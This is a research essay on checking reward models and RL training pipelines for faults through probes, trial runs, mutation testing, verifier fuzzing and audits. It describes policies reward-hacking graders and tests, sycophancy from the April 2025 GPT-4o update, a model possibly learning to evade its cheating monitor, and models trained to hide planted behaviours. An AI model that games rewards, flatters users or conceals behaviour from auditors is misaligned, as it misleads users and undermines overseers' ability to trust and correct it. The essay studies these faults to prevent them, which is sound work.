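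Another limit is that a trait the judge also likes never counts as a bias, so flattery subtle enough to please both the judge and the reward model would go undetected. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* instead collects human preferences on 100 matched pairs for each trait and measures how often the reward model disagrees with the majority.

### Faults that probes catch and faults they pass

Value probes are the most direct test for accidental features. They can also detect a wrong target, which held-out accuracy does not, because the developer sets the expected result instead of taking it from the labellers. This only works if the developer's judgement of the right result is better than the labellers'.

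A probe that covers a slice of the data will reveal a reversal there. In the running example, a refusal probe on dangerous requests would come out strongly negative. A probe reveals wrong weights only if it scores the combined reward, since each signal can look acceptable by itself. A developer would test the combined reward for the kind of flattery GPT-4o's 2025 update became known for.

Format faults can make a biased reward model pass a probe. If the code reads the score at the wrong token, the score differences for every trait may be close to zero, which looks like an unbiased reward. Each set of probes therefore needs to include a trait that should raise the score, such as correctness, tested by comparing a correct answer with a wrong one.

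A targeted probe does not detect missing input unless the trait depends on the missing part. It also does not detect leaked input if the matched replies carry the same hidden reasoning, but a developer can test for this by keeping the reply fixed and putting the trait in the reasoning. For a verifier that returns only pass or fail, the mean difference is a difference in pass rates, and the probe reveals a loophole only if one of the replies uses it.

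## What does comparing checkpoints from a short run add?

Before the full run, the developer can train the policy briefly, save checkpoints and compare them with the starting model. This tests the reward on replies that the policy learned to write because they earned reward, whereas probes and sorted samples test it on replies that a person, a program or the starting model wrote. The trial run requires some training, so it takes more compute than the other checks and makes most sense once those have passed.

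### Faults that need training to appear

Sometimes the harm comes from how the reward interacts with the rest of the setup. The reward in *Better Call Reward* counted citations, legal terms and words. It rose with length up to about 308 words, but the software cut every reply off at 256 tokens, which is less text. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line. As replies grew to fill the limit, that line was cut off, and the share with a properly formatted answer dropped from 90% to 11%. Known pairs would have shown that this reward ignores correctness, but not that the policy would stop answering.

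Changes that are harmless one at a time can also be harmful in combination. Suppose a reward takes 0.5 off flattering replies, and a team tests three changes that each shrink this penalty by 0.2. One change alone leaves a penalty of 0.3, but all three turn it into a bonus of 0.1. At β = 0.1, a policy that starts out flattering in 5% of replies would end up flattering in 0.3% of them with one change and 12.5% with all three. A flattery probe on the combined reward would reveal this. A trial run with all three changes can reveal it even if nobody suspected flattery, provided someone reads the replies.

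Training a policy can also expose reward-model flaws that best-of-n selection can't. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies against reward models and used two independent reward models to measure quality. In one pairing, formatting accounted for 35% of the reward gain that the independent models did not support. With best-of-256 selection from the same starting model, formatting accounted for none of the unsupported gain. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that reward models that reason before scoring beat simpler ones on validation data, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains on them.

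### Setting up the trial

The developer takes a small share of the training prompts, with some from every source, and runs the real training code on them with all the reward signals combined. For the Olmo run that took 134,000 GPU-hours, a 2% trial would use about 2,700. If the full run raises its learning rate gradually at the start, the trial has to continue past that stage, or the model will barely change. The developer then samples responses from the starting model and each checkpoint, using the same sampling settings and the same set of prompts that the trial did not train on.

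People then compare pairs of replies without knowing which model wrote which. If they truly prefer the checkpoint 60% of the time, about 200 pairs give a good chance of distinguishing this from an even split. Detecting a 55% preference takes nearly 800 pairs. They should also write down how the replies differ.

An independent reward model can judge many more pairs. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in commercial use, measured how often its reward models preferred the new model's reply to the old one's on conversations not used in training. This is sensible, but those reward models were trained for optimisation, so a high win rate may only confirm that training worked. The judge should be trained on different data and preferably built on a different base model.

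The score used to compare checkpoints should also depend on different features from the reward. *Better Call Reward* used a score designed to detect lawyerly style without substance, but it depended almost entirely on length, which also raised the reward. After training, the score was close to its maximum for nearly every reply and could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

Simple counts need no judge. The developer can count words per reply, refusals, missing answers and the frequency of every word. Counting answer letters exposed the fault in the cut-off-story experiment, and word counts would suit a habit like ChatGPT's goblins. Wang and colleagues measured two behaviours in policies trained for 600 steps:

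| Policy | Factual questions left unanswered | Invents details about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, trained with Qwen-based reward model | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen, trained with Llama-based reward model | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, before training | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, trained with Qwen-based reward model | 10% | 100% |
| Llama, trained with Llama-based reward model | 98% | 30% |

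The two reward models had the same held-out accuracy, 79.8%, but policies trained with one learned to make things up, while policies trained with the other learned to explain how to look up the answer instead of giving it.

### How many replies to compare

Suppose the refusal rate rises from 2% to 4%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of replies needed from each model is about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

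The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

| Change in rate | Replies needed from each model |
|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | about 135 |
| 2% to 4% | about 1,140 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,500 |

With only 200 replies from each model, the developer would expect four refusals before and eight after, and would have about a one-in-five chance of detecting the change.

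The formula treats the two sets of replies as unrelated, but using the same prompts for both can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, the checkpoint refuses everything the starting model refused plus another 2% of prompts, so in every disagreement the checkpoint is the one that refuses. Six such disagreements are enough for a significant result, and about 400 prompts would usually produce them. Real samples are noisier, so the true requirement is somewhere between 400 and 1,140.

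In the running example, a proportional set of 1,140 prompts contains only 57 safety prompts. That is too few to detect even a fall in refusals from 10% to 2%, so the safety source needs a larger set of its own.

If a developer compares 300 traits and training changed none of them, a 5% threshold still produces about 15 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.05/300 makes even one false alarm unlikely, but raises the requirement for the refusal example from 1,140 to about 3,100 replies per model. Testing the flagged traits again on fresh replies requires fewer replies and cuts the expected false alarms from 15 to less than one.

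The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is another option. The developer sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and then accepts the first k traits. With q = 0.05, about 5% of accepted differences will be false on average, at most. With 300 traits, the tenth smallest p-value would have to be 0.0017 or lower for ten traits to pass.

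### When reward rises and quality falls

The clearest sign of trouble is a training reward that rises while an independent measure falls. A weaker sign is a reward that rises much faster than the independent measure. Wang and colleagues express this as

$$1 - \frac{\Delta\,\text{independent score}}{\Delta\,\text{training reward}}$$

with both scores put on a common scale. The result is 0 if the independent models support the whole gain and 1 if they support none of it, and it exceeds 1 if quality falls. They don't calculate it until the reward has risen by at least 0.25 standard deviations, because the ratio is unstable before that. By the end of training, it was between 0.41 and 0.66, although quality had mostly levelled off instead of collapsing.

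The "independent" models in that study are from the Skywork family and have faults of their own. One automated search found that a Skywork model favoured made-up content. A judge from another family agreed with them on about 86% of pairs, which is reassuring, but the judge and the models could still share mistakes.

The pattern of rising reward and falling quality has been known for years, but it was hard to measure because human labels are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this by letting a large reward model play the part of the human labellers. They fitted smaller reward models to its labels and optimised against those. True reward first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL from the starting model, and a and b are fitted constants, the curves were

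$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

With invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-N curve gives a true reward of 0.75 at a KL of 1. True reward peaks at 1 when the KL reaches 4, then falls back to 0.75 at 9, and the whole gain is gone at 16. A trial that stops at a KL of 1 covers only the rise.

A developer might be able to predict the peak by fitting the curve to a short trial. Gao and colleagues had some success with this for best-of-N. They chose the formula using up to 1,000 samples and then tested it with up to 60,000. But they warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the starting point, and a short trial stays mostly in that region.

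*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for direct preference methods. It fitted the reinforcement learning formula to them, using GPT-4's choices as the measure of quality. A trial run is especially useful for these methods because they have no fixed reward model to test beforehand. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analysed rewards that misrank the very best replies. The results can look acceptable at a small KL and then collapse as the KL grows. A reward that ranks only the top 10% of replies correctly does much better.

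The amount of preference data also limits how far optimisation can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where K is the permitted KL, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true rewards and p the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. If p is 0.01, then 1,000 comparisons support a KL of about 3, and 100,000 support about 7.6. Beyond that, more drift can't raise the limit. A formula of this form fitted their experiments closely, but those used best-of-N and reweighted replies, not reinforcement learning.

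Bad rewards can produce different curves. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis in which quality can also rise throughout, fall immediately, or fall and then recover. An early fall is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the full run would fail.

A developer can get an earlier warning from the individual replies than from their average. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses a simplified model of training, in which each reply becomes more or less likely in proportion to how far its reward is from the average. The next change in true quality q is then proportional to its covariance with the reward r:

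$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[q] \;\propto\; \mathrm{Cov}(r, q)$$

In the three-reply example from the beginning, this covariance is 0.012 for the starting model. At β = 0.1, where average quality is still above its starting level, the covariance has already fallen to 0.001, and at β = 0.05 it is −0.008. The calculation needs only replies from the checkpoint with both scores, but it is only as reliable as the independent score.

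### Letting a language model describe the differences

Automated comparison methods ask a language model to describe how two models differ, and then test the description.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, group prompts by topic and collect replies from the two models being compared. For each topic, one language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and proposes a difference. A second language model scores replies to new prompts by how well they match that description, without knowing which model wrote them. The difference counts as real if the scores separate the two models after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for testing many differences.

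Tests of the method compared a model instructed to adopt one of 36 personas with the same model without the instructions. At least one description identified the persona in every run, and on average 65% of the topics produced a correct description. The descriptions also distinguished the two models, with a randomly chosen reply from the model described outscoring one from the other model 94% of the time. But a short training run may change a model far less than an instruction to adopt a persona does.

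The results on real changes are more informative. Pope and colleagues examined a model after ten edits to its factual knowledge. A standard test with yes-or-no answers showed almost no change in its behaviour, but the automated descriptions showed the model drifting into Albanian and Soviet politics, probably because some edits concerned that region. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of 135 proposed differences held up on prompts about personality, but about 10 of 50 did on prompts about people and other named subjects. The choice of prompts can therefore determine whether a side effect appears. Each proposal cost about nine cents to generate and test.

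*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar method with one based on sparse autoencoders, using 1,000 real user prompts. Both methods detected that a model trained on risky financial advice had begun to give harmful advice, although this appeared in only 3.4% of the test pairs. Only the first method detected that the model's replies had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68, which a one-line length count would also have found. Both also detected that a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. A manual check confirmed this, finding tables in 13.9% of the preview's replies and 0.7% of the stable version's.

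Kempf and colleagues also tested a model from earlier work that was supposed to assume the user was a woman. Neither method found this planted behaviour. Few of the prompts called for a reply that would reveal the assumption, and none of the model's replies stated it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI was already comparing new models with old ones when it released a ChatGPT update that was widely criticised for sycophancy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company usually tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one model and then evaluated the result. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself.

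One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, so the new signal probably made the model more sycophantic. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates the causes. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these ratings, and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. He also argues that OpenAI's training had grown more complex faster than its evaluations had expanded.

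The new model did well in offline tests, including tests of its behaviour, and the small number of users who got it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the good test results.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. The technology news site The Decoder summarises New York Times reporting that a version called "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. Either way, people who had talked to the model noticed something that the measurements did not show.

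The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

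OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, let some users try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. In its first statement, OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, but it did not promise in either statement to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

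### What a comparison aimed at flattery could have shown

The comparison needs a narrower question than which reply people prefer, such as which reply endorses the user's plan more strongly or which leaves out an obvious risk. Asking people for their preference would not have helped, because the A/B tests had already done roughly that. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to look preferable without giving better answers.

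The comparison also needs the right prompts. Many sycophancy tests check whether a model abandons a correct fact when the user disagrees, and a model could pass those while praising a reckless decision. VentureBeat's *After GPT-4o backlash, researchers benchmark models on moral endorsement* reports on a later test that uses requests for personal advice, where the flattery is less explicit. The public test Syco-bench measures in four separate parts whether a model sides with the user in an argument, copies the user's position, favours ideas credited to the user, and plays along with delusions. Models' scores on the four parts correlate only weakly, so a developer who ran just one could easily have missed the problem.

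If the old model endorsed rash plans in 10% of conversations and the new one in 20% (invented figures), comparing only about 200 replies from each would probably have revealed the difference. The old model's score matters because existing chatbots are sycophantic too, so a high score for the new one could have looked normal on its own.

It is unclear whether the test would have worked on this particular update. The former OpenAI tester Steven Adler raises the same question in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, and OpenAI's post-mortem includes no before-and-after measurements that could answer it. A test on finished versions would very likely have found the behaviour, because it was obvious to users within days. It is harder to say whether the behaviour was already visible after 2% of training.

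### What short runs miss

The main weakness of a short run is that it can miss slow effects. In one run by Wang and colleagues, the unsupported share of the reward gain rose from 0.07 after 50 steps to 0.39 after 600. Formatting accounted for none of the unsupported gain at step 100 but later became the largest source they identified by rewriting replies. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes a run in which sycophancy fell from 31% to 23% early in training and later rose to 34%. With only 100 test questions, part of that swing could be noise, but a trial that stopped at the low point would have looked like a success.

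A short trial also moves the policy less than its share of the steps would suggest. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a trial with a tenth of the steps covers about a hundredth of the KL. One remedy is to run a second trial with a smaller penalty, which pushes the policy further in the same time. In their experiments, the penalty acted much like stopping early, so the second trial should give a preview of a longer run. They caution that this may depend on the training settings. An exploratory result from Wang and colleagues is consistent with this effect of the penalty. After its peak, quality fell by 0.067 standard deviations with a very small penalty, compared with at most 0.007 with penalties ten and fifty times as large.

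A small KL doesn't guarantee safety either. In the legal-reasoning run, accuracy had fallen by a third when the logged KL was only 0.007.

Rare behaviour is hard to catch at any stage. If a checkpoint does something dangerous once in 10,000 replies, a set of 1,140 replies has an 89% chance of containing no example. Automated descriptions don't solve this, because they summarise typical replies.

Comparing a checkpoint with the starting model also misses any fault that the starting model already has. Before reinforcement learning, the policies in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* often adopted a wrong answer when the user suggested it. The suggestion raised the share of wrong answers by 57 percentage points for the Qwen policy and 64 for the Llama policy. After 600 steps, these figures had moved by no more than 9 points in any of the four pairings, so a test for changes would have found little.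 The reward models scored sycophantic answers about the same as other answers, so training did not discourage them. A developer should therefore record each checkpoint's own rate of sycophancy as well as the change from the starting model.

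## How can one measure the share of defects a check catches?

Each check described so far misses some faults, and a developer with limited time would want to know which one misses the fewest. That requires each check's detection rate, which is the number of faults it catches divided by the number present. Nobody can calculate this rate from the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, because the total number of faults is unknown. Incident reports cover only faults that someone found and a company decided to disclose. They leave out faults that developers fixed before training, which rarely seem worth writing up, and faults that nobody has noticed.

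Judging a check only by published cases can make a good check look useless. Suppose 100 faults enter a company's pipelines in a year, and reading printed inputs catches 80 of them. Of the other 20, five cause visible trouble and end up in public reports. The check missed every published fault, even though it caught 80% of all faults. Anthropic's review of its training environments, which missed the Mythos Preview leak but fixed numerous other problems, may be an example.

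### Planting faults on purpose

Software engineers measure the share of faults their tests catch by planting the faults themselves. In *mutation testing*, they make many copies of a program, put one known fault in each, and count how many copies their tests flag. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) credits the idea to DeMillo and colleagues and cites evidence that the resulting score is a useful guide to how well the tests detect real faults.

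A developer could do the same with a reward pipeline. Some copies should have no fault, because a check that always raises the alarm would otherwise look perfect. Two rates then describe the check:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{faulty copies flagged}}{\text{faulty copies}}, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{\text{clean copies flagged}}{\text{clean copies}}$$

The results below are invented. The check flags a copy if its reward model's accuracy on 1,000 independently labelled pairs is more than three points below normal.

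| Planted fault | Copies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All labels swapped | 10 | 10 |
| Labels swapped in one small source | 10 | 4 |
| Score read at the wrong token | 10 | 10 |
| Documents cut off | 10 | 5 |
| Name of the reply's author left in the template | 10 | 0 |
| None | 50 | 2 |

The check caught 29 of the 50 planted faults, a detection rate of 58%, and its false-alarm rate is 4%. The detection rate depends on the mix of faults, and would be 73% if the developer hadn't planted the leaked names. The separate rows for each type of fault are more useful than the overall rate, but ten copies per row is not many. A check that catches 26% of leaked names would still miss all ten about one time in twenty.

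The share of this check's alarms that are genuine also depends on how common faults are. It is 62% if one real pipeline in ten is faulty, but only 13% if one in a hundred is.

### Mutation testing for machine learning

A planted fault may not change a program's behavior. For example, if the faulty copy cuts documents off at 4,000 tokens and the longest document has 3,000, no check should flag it. In machine learning, a clean program can also do worse than usual by chance when someone retrains it.

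DeepCrime, a tool that plants faults in the code of neural networks, deals with both problems. According to *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024), it has 24 kinds of fault, derived from 793 real ones, which alter such things as the training data, the loss function and the optimiser. *DeepMetis* (2021) explains that DeepCrime by default retrains the original program and each faulty version 20 times, then uses a statistical test to decide whether a fault made a difference. The score of a test set is

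$$\frac{\text{faults detected on both the test data and the training data}}{\text{faults detected on the training data}}$$

so faults with no measurable effect on the training data don't count against the tests.

Retraining each version 20 times takes a lot of compute, since 40 faults require 800 runs, plus 20 for the original. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) uses only five pairs of runs, with the same random seed for both runs in a pair. At its 5% threshold, a fault counts only if the faulty version does worse in all five pairs. That has a 1 in 32 chance of happening by luck, or about 3%, while any less consistent result has at least a 2 in 32 chance, or 6%. Altering the weights of a trained network also saves compute, but *MuFF* (2025) reports that an earlier tool of this kind produced faults that were less sensitive to the quality of the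 tests.

Measuring this share is easier for reward pipelines because developers can test many faults without retraining. A developer can fit one reward model and then plant a wrong token position, a flipped sign or a bad weighting in the code that uses its score. Only faults in the pairs, the labels or the fitting code require a new reward model.

Planted faults may not resemble real ones. DeepCrime plants one fault at a time, while real programs often have several at once, as *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) points out. It warns that conclusions based on planted faults could be misleading if those faults behave differently from real ones. Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) made the planted faults in *μPRL* more realistic by deriving them from a catalogue of real reinforcement learning bugs. But these tools come from general machine learning and reinforcement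 learning, and their scores don't show whether a sign test or a flattery probe would catch a fault in a preference pipeline.

*BuggyMLE* (2026) uses a task closer to a developer reading code. It plants one, five or ten bugs in machine-learning projects and has an AI agent try to repair them. In one project with a single silent bug, a small untuned model mistook a gap of 0.005 in the validation score for the defect. It spent 43 turns adjusting settings, never opened the file that produced the submission, and did not fix the bug. A version of the model trained on such tasks inspected the submission code directly.

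### Fuzzing a verifier

Verifiers are much easier to test in this way, because they are ordinary programs that run quickly. Ray wrote deliberately faulty verifiers for arithmetic answers, tool calls and short Python programs. (A tool call is a structured message that asks other software to do something, written here in a text format called JSON.) The faults fall into eleven classes:

| Verifier | Planted faults |
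|---|---|
| Mathematics | Takes the first number anywhere; needs no marked final answer; ignores contradictory answers; accepts nearby values |
| Tool calls | Checks only that required fields exist; ignores extra fields; misses duplicate fields; picks a JSON object out of other text |
| Code | Runs only the visible tests; accepts printed text as a result; has no time limit |

Ray then used *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program many generated inputs to expose its mistakes. The generated outputs came with labels saying whether they were right, and each went to both a faulty verifier and a strict one. Averaged over ten runs, the faulty verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict ones accepted none. Ray also added the fixes one at a time:

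| Verifier | Wrong outputs accepted after each fix |
|---|---|
| Mathematics (120 wrong) | 100 at first; 28 with a marked final answer required; 28 with contradictions rejected; 0 with a tight tolerance |
| Tool calls (500 wrong) | 437 at first; 374 with the tool's name checked; 187 with argument values checked; 124 with extra fields rejected; 62 with duplicates rejected; 0 with exactly one JSON object required |
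| Code (100 wrong) | 55 at first; 26 with printed text ignored; 0 with hidden tests; no change from checking function names or adding a time limit |

These percentages describe the faulty verifiers, not the share of faults that fuzzing catches, and they depend heavily on which wrong outputs Ray generated. The tool-call counts drop by roughly one eighth of the total at each step, except at the argument check, which removes three eighths. That check probably looks most valuable because it covers three of the eight kinds of altered tool call Ray lists. A real policy wouldn't make all eight kinds of mistake equally often.

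The fixes for contradictions, function names and time limits changed nothing. This doesn't show that they are useless, because once the earlier fixes were in place, the generated outputs could no longer reveal those three faults. The three fixes might have made a measurable difference if they had been applied in a different order.

The strict verifiers' perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the tool-call and code tests contained no correct outputs. A verifier that rejected everything would have scored just as well. A smaller test of 20 programs included four correct ones. The strict verifier accepted those four and rejected the other 16, while the faulty verifier accepted all 20.

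Ray also ran the method on real open-source validators. A popular mathematics checker, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right number but didn't mark it as the final answer, so accepting them is an error only if the developer requires the marking. A stricter checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60. A third tool, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but it had failed to parse any of them, so the result doesn't show how well it validates.

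A stricter checker can reject more correct answers. Of the 100 test answers, the SymPy checker parsed 76 and accepted 40, while math-verify parsed 90 and accepted 50. Ray presents this as a trade-off, but both checkers accepted all 40 correct answers, and the ten others that math-verify accepted were wrong. The stricter checker would wrongly reject answers only if the test included more unusual correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that other studies have found such errors. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Another study rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms, and four common checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. A developer should fuzz a checker with both rewritten correct answers and wrong ones.

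Ray used toy tasks, chose the faults, wrote the strict verifiers and generated the outputs. In part of the study, Ray also treated the strict verifier's judgments as ground truth. A simple search that rewrote answer templates to raise the reward from the faulty mathematics verifier reached an average reward of 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 15% of the results. The study trained no language model, so it shows that such faults are easy to exploit but doesn't show that a policy would exploit them.

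### Audits of real coding tasks

Real tasks don't come with wrong outputs already labelled, so the measured flaw rate depends on who looks for them. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with tests and a reference fix for each. A language model wrote patches meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran each passing patch and the reference fix on a few inputs, and called a task hackable if any passing patch behaved differently from the fix.

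| Attacker | Tasks with any difference | Tasks with a difference on an input the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rate ranges from 8% to 58%, even though every row uses the same tasks. The right-hand column is the safer measure, because a patch that differs on some obscure input may be a legitimate alternative. Comparing patches with the fix also removed false alarms. Without this step, the top-left figure would have been 28.6%, because on three tasks the only passing "attacks" were the correct fix itself.

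When Rajan tried to repair the tasks, a model's verdicts on the repairs were often wrong. One model wrote new tests to block the attacks, and 61.9% of the tests with a clear result failed on the reference fix. A second model judged whether the tests worked. Running the code could settle 61 of its positive verdicts, and 31 of those were right. In the cleanest comparison, it rated seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed one. The audit software also had faults that raised no errors. One script read the attacks from a file that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 attacks it used were wrong.

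The same paper contains a rare direct comparison of two checks. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, damaged them in 780 known ways, such as scaling them or inserting invalid values, and ran the results through the tasks' graders. Five graders accepted output that was clearly wrong. An AI agent given an hour per task to cheat the graders had finished four of those five tasks and had not managed to cheat on any of them. An attacker looks for shortcuts a policy might take, while damaged outputs expose loose tolerances and fields the grader never reads.

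In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether an audit before training can predict where a policy will earn undeserved reward. Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each of a set of short Python problems from the untrained policy, and flagged those that passed the original tests (about three tests per problem) but failed a larger set of about 105. Zhang then trained the policy on the original tests. The problems that looked worst in the audit were mostly those where wrong answers later earned reward (rank correlation 0.80).

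Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded answers that had failed the larger test set, and could confirm a real bug in only 48% of them. The stricter tests also had errors, so counting every failure as a bug would have roughly doubled the apparent number of wrongly rewarded answers. The flaws did little damage to training. A policy trained on the larger tests scored only 0.2 points higher on new problems, although the model was small and trained for only 400 steps.

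Misses are hard to count even with human review. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 problems on which cheating was easy, and compared hidden tests, language-model judges and a detector for edited test files with human review. On clearly specified problems, a GPT-5 judge missed none of the confirmed cases and raised one false alarm. Hidden tests did worse, missing three of Claude Code's shortcuts. But people reviewed only 27 solutions, nearly all of which an automatic method had flagged, plus a sample of the rest, so the figures would probably leave out a cheat that every method missed.

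The overlap between two checks gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. If one check finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 12 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12, or 25. Together the checks found 23, so about two remain. The formula assumes that the checks miss faults independently, and the estimated total is too low if they tend to miss the same faults. Independence is a poor assumption for language models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that they were worth about two independent votes.

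If a detector is used in training, its own flags can't reliably measure how well it worked. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained a coding model with a monitor that penalised suspicious behaviour, such as looking up the published fix. The share of tasks passed with such behaviour fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. However, these figures come from the same monitor, so the model may partly have learned to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The team updated the monitor's patterns during training to limit this. The share of tasks passed by any means fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, which fits with the monitor having blocked some shortcuts.

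The Qwen Team had a better reference for evaluating its task filter, a language model that judges whether a task's tests match its instructions: a set of tasks labelled by people. If "positive" in the paper's figures means a good task, the best version of the filter recognised 87% of the good tasks, and 76% of the tasks it approved were good. These figures don't give the share of bad tasks it caught, which also depends on how many bad tasks were in the set.

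### Which flaws will training find?

A check that catches nine flaws out of ten may still miss the one that ruins the run. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which flaw that would be. They took seven language models used as graders of mathematics answers and measured how often each accepted 14 kinds of worthless reply, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". They also measured how often the starting policy wrote each kind. Multiplying the two gives what they call exposure:

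$$\text{exposure} = N \times P(\text{policy writes it}) \times P(\text{grader accepts it})$$

where N is the number of replies per training step, 256 in their runs. Suppose a grader accepts a lone bracket 90% of the time and the policy writes one in 0.3% of replies. That earns 0.7 rewards per step. A bare claim that the answer is correct, accepted 50% of the time and written in 4% of replies, earns 5.1. A list of flaws sorted by acceptance rate would put the bracket first, but the bare claim is the greater danger.

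The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. The policy never came to exploit a flaw with an exposure below 1.92. In some runs a second flaw with a higher acceptance rate later replaced the first, so exposure predicts which flaw the policy exploits first better than which one it exploits by the end.

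The graders' flaws were real, but Lyu and colleagues had to plant the habits of exploiting them in the policy. Only 19 of the policy's 174,760 natural replies fell into any of the 14 kinds of exploit, and without planting, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. The policy was also small, and it exploited the flaws only on hard problems, where a reply that cheats is often the only one in its group to receive any reward.

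In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted the fault in the reward instead. They added a bonus to a grader's score whenever a reply contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. They then ran detectors on the training logs without giving them any information about the bonus. An agent that compared early and late replies found the problem in all six runs, while monitors that judged each step separately missed it in three. The comparison included no clean runs, so it gives no false-alarm rate. A trial that ended at step 60 would have missed all six cases, because the policy had not yet started exploiting the bonus in any of them.

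### Blind audits of trained models

Other researchers plant the defect in a finished model and ask an investigator to find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, deferring to users or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could talk to the model and then make ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

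With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time when researchers had planted the behaviour by training the target on documents describing it, but much less often when they had trained the target on examples of it.

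Detection rates varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. In ordinary conversation, the agent identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but deference to users, which is related to sycophancy, in only 17. When it could read transcripts from an automatic testing tool called Petri, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 attempts and deference in 41. Petri more than doubled the detection of deference, although it appeared to make detection slightly worse overall.

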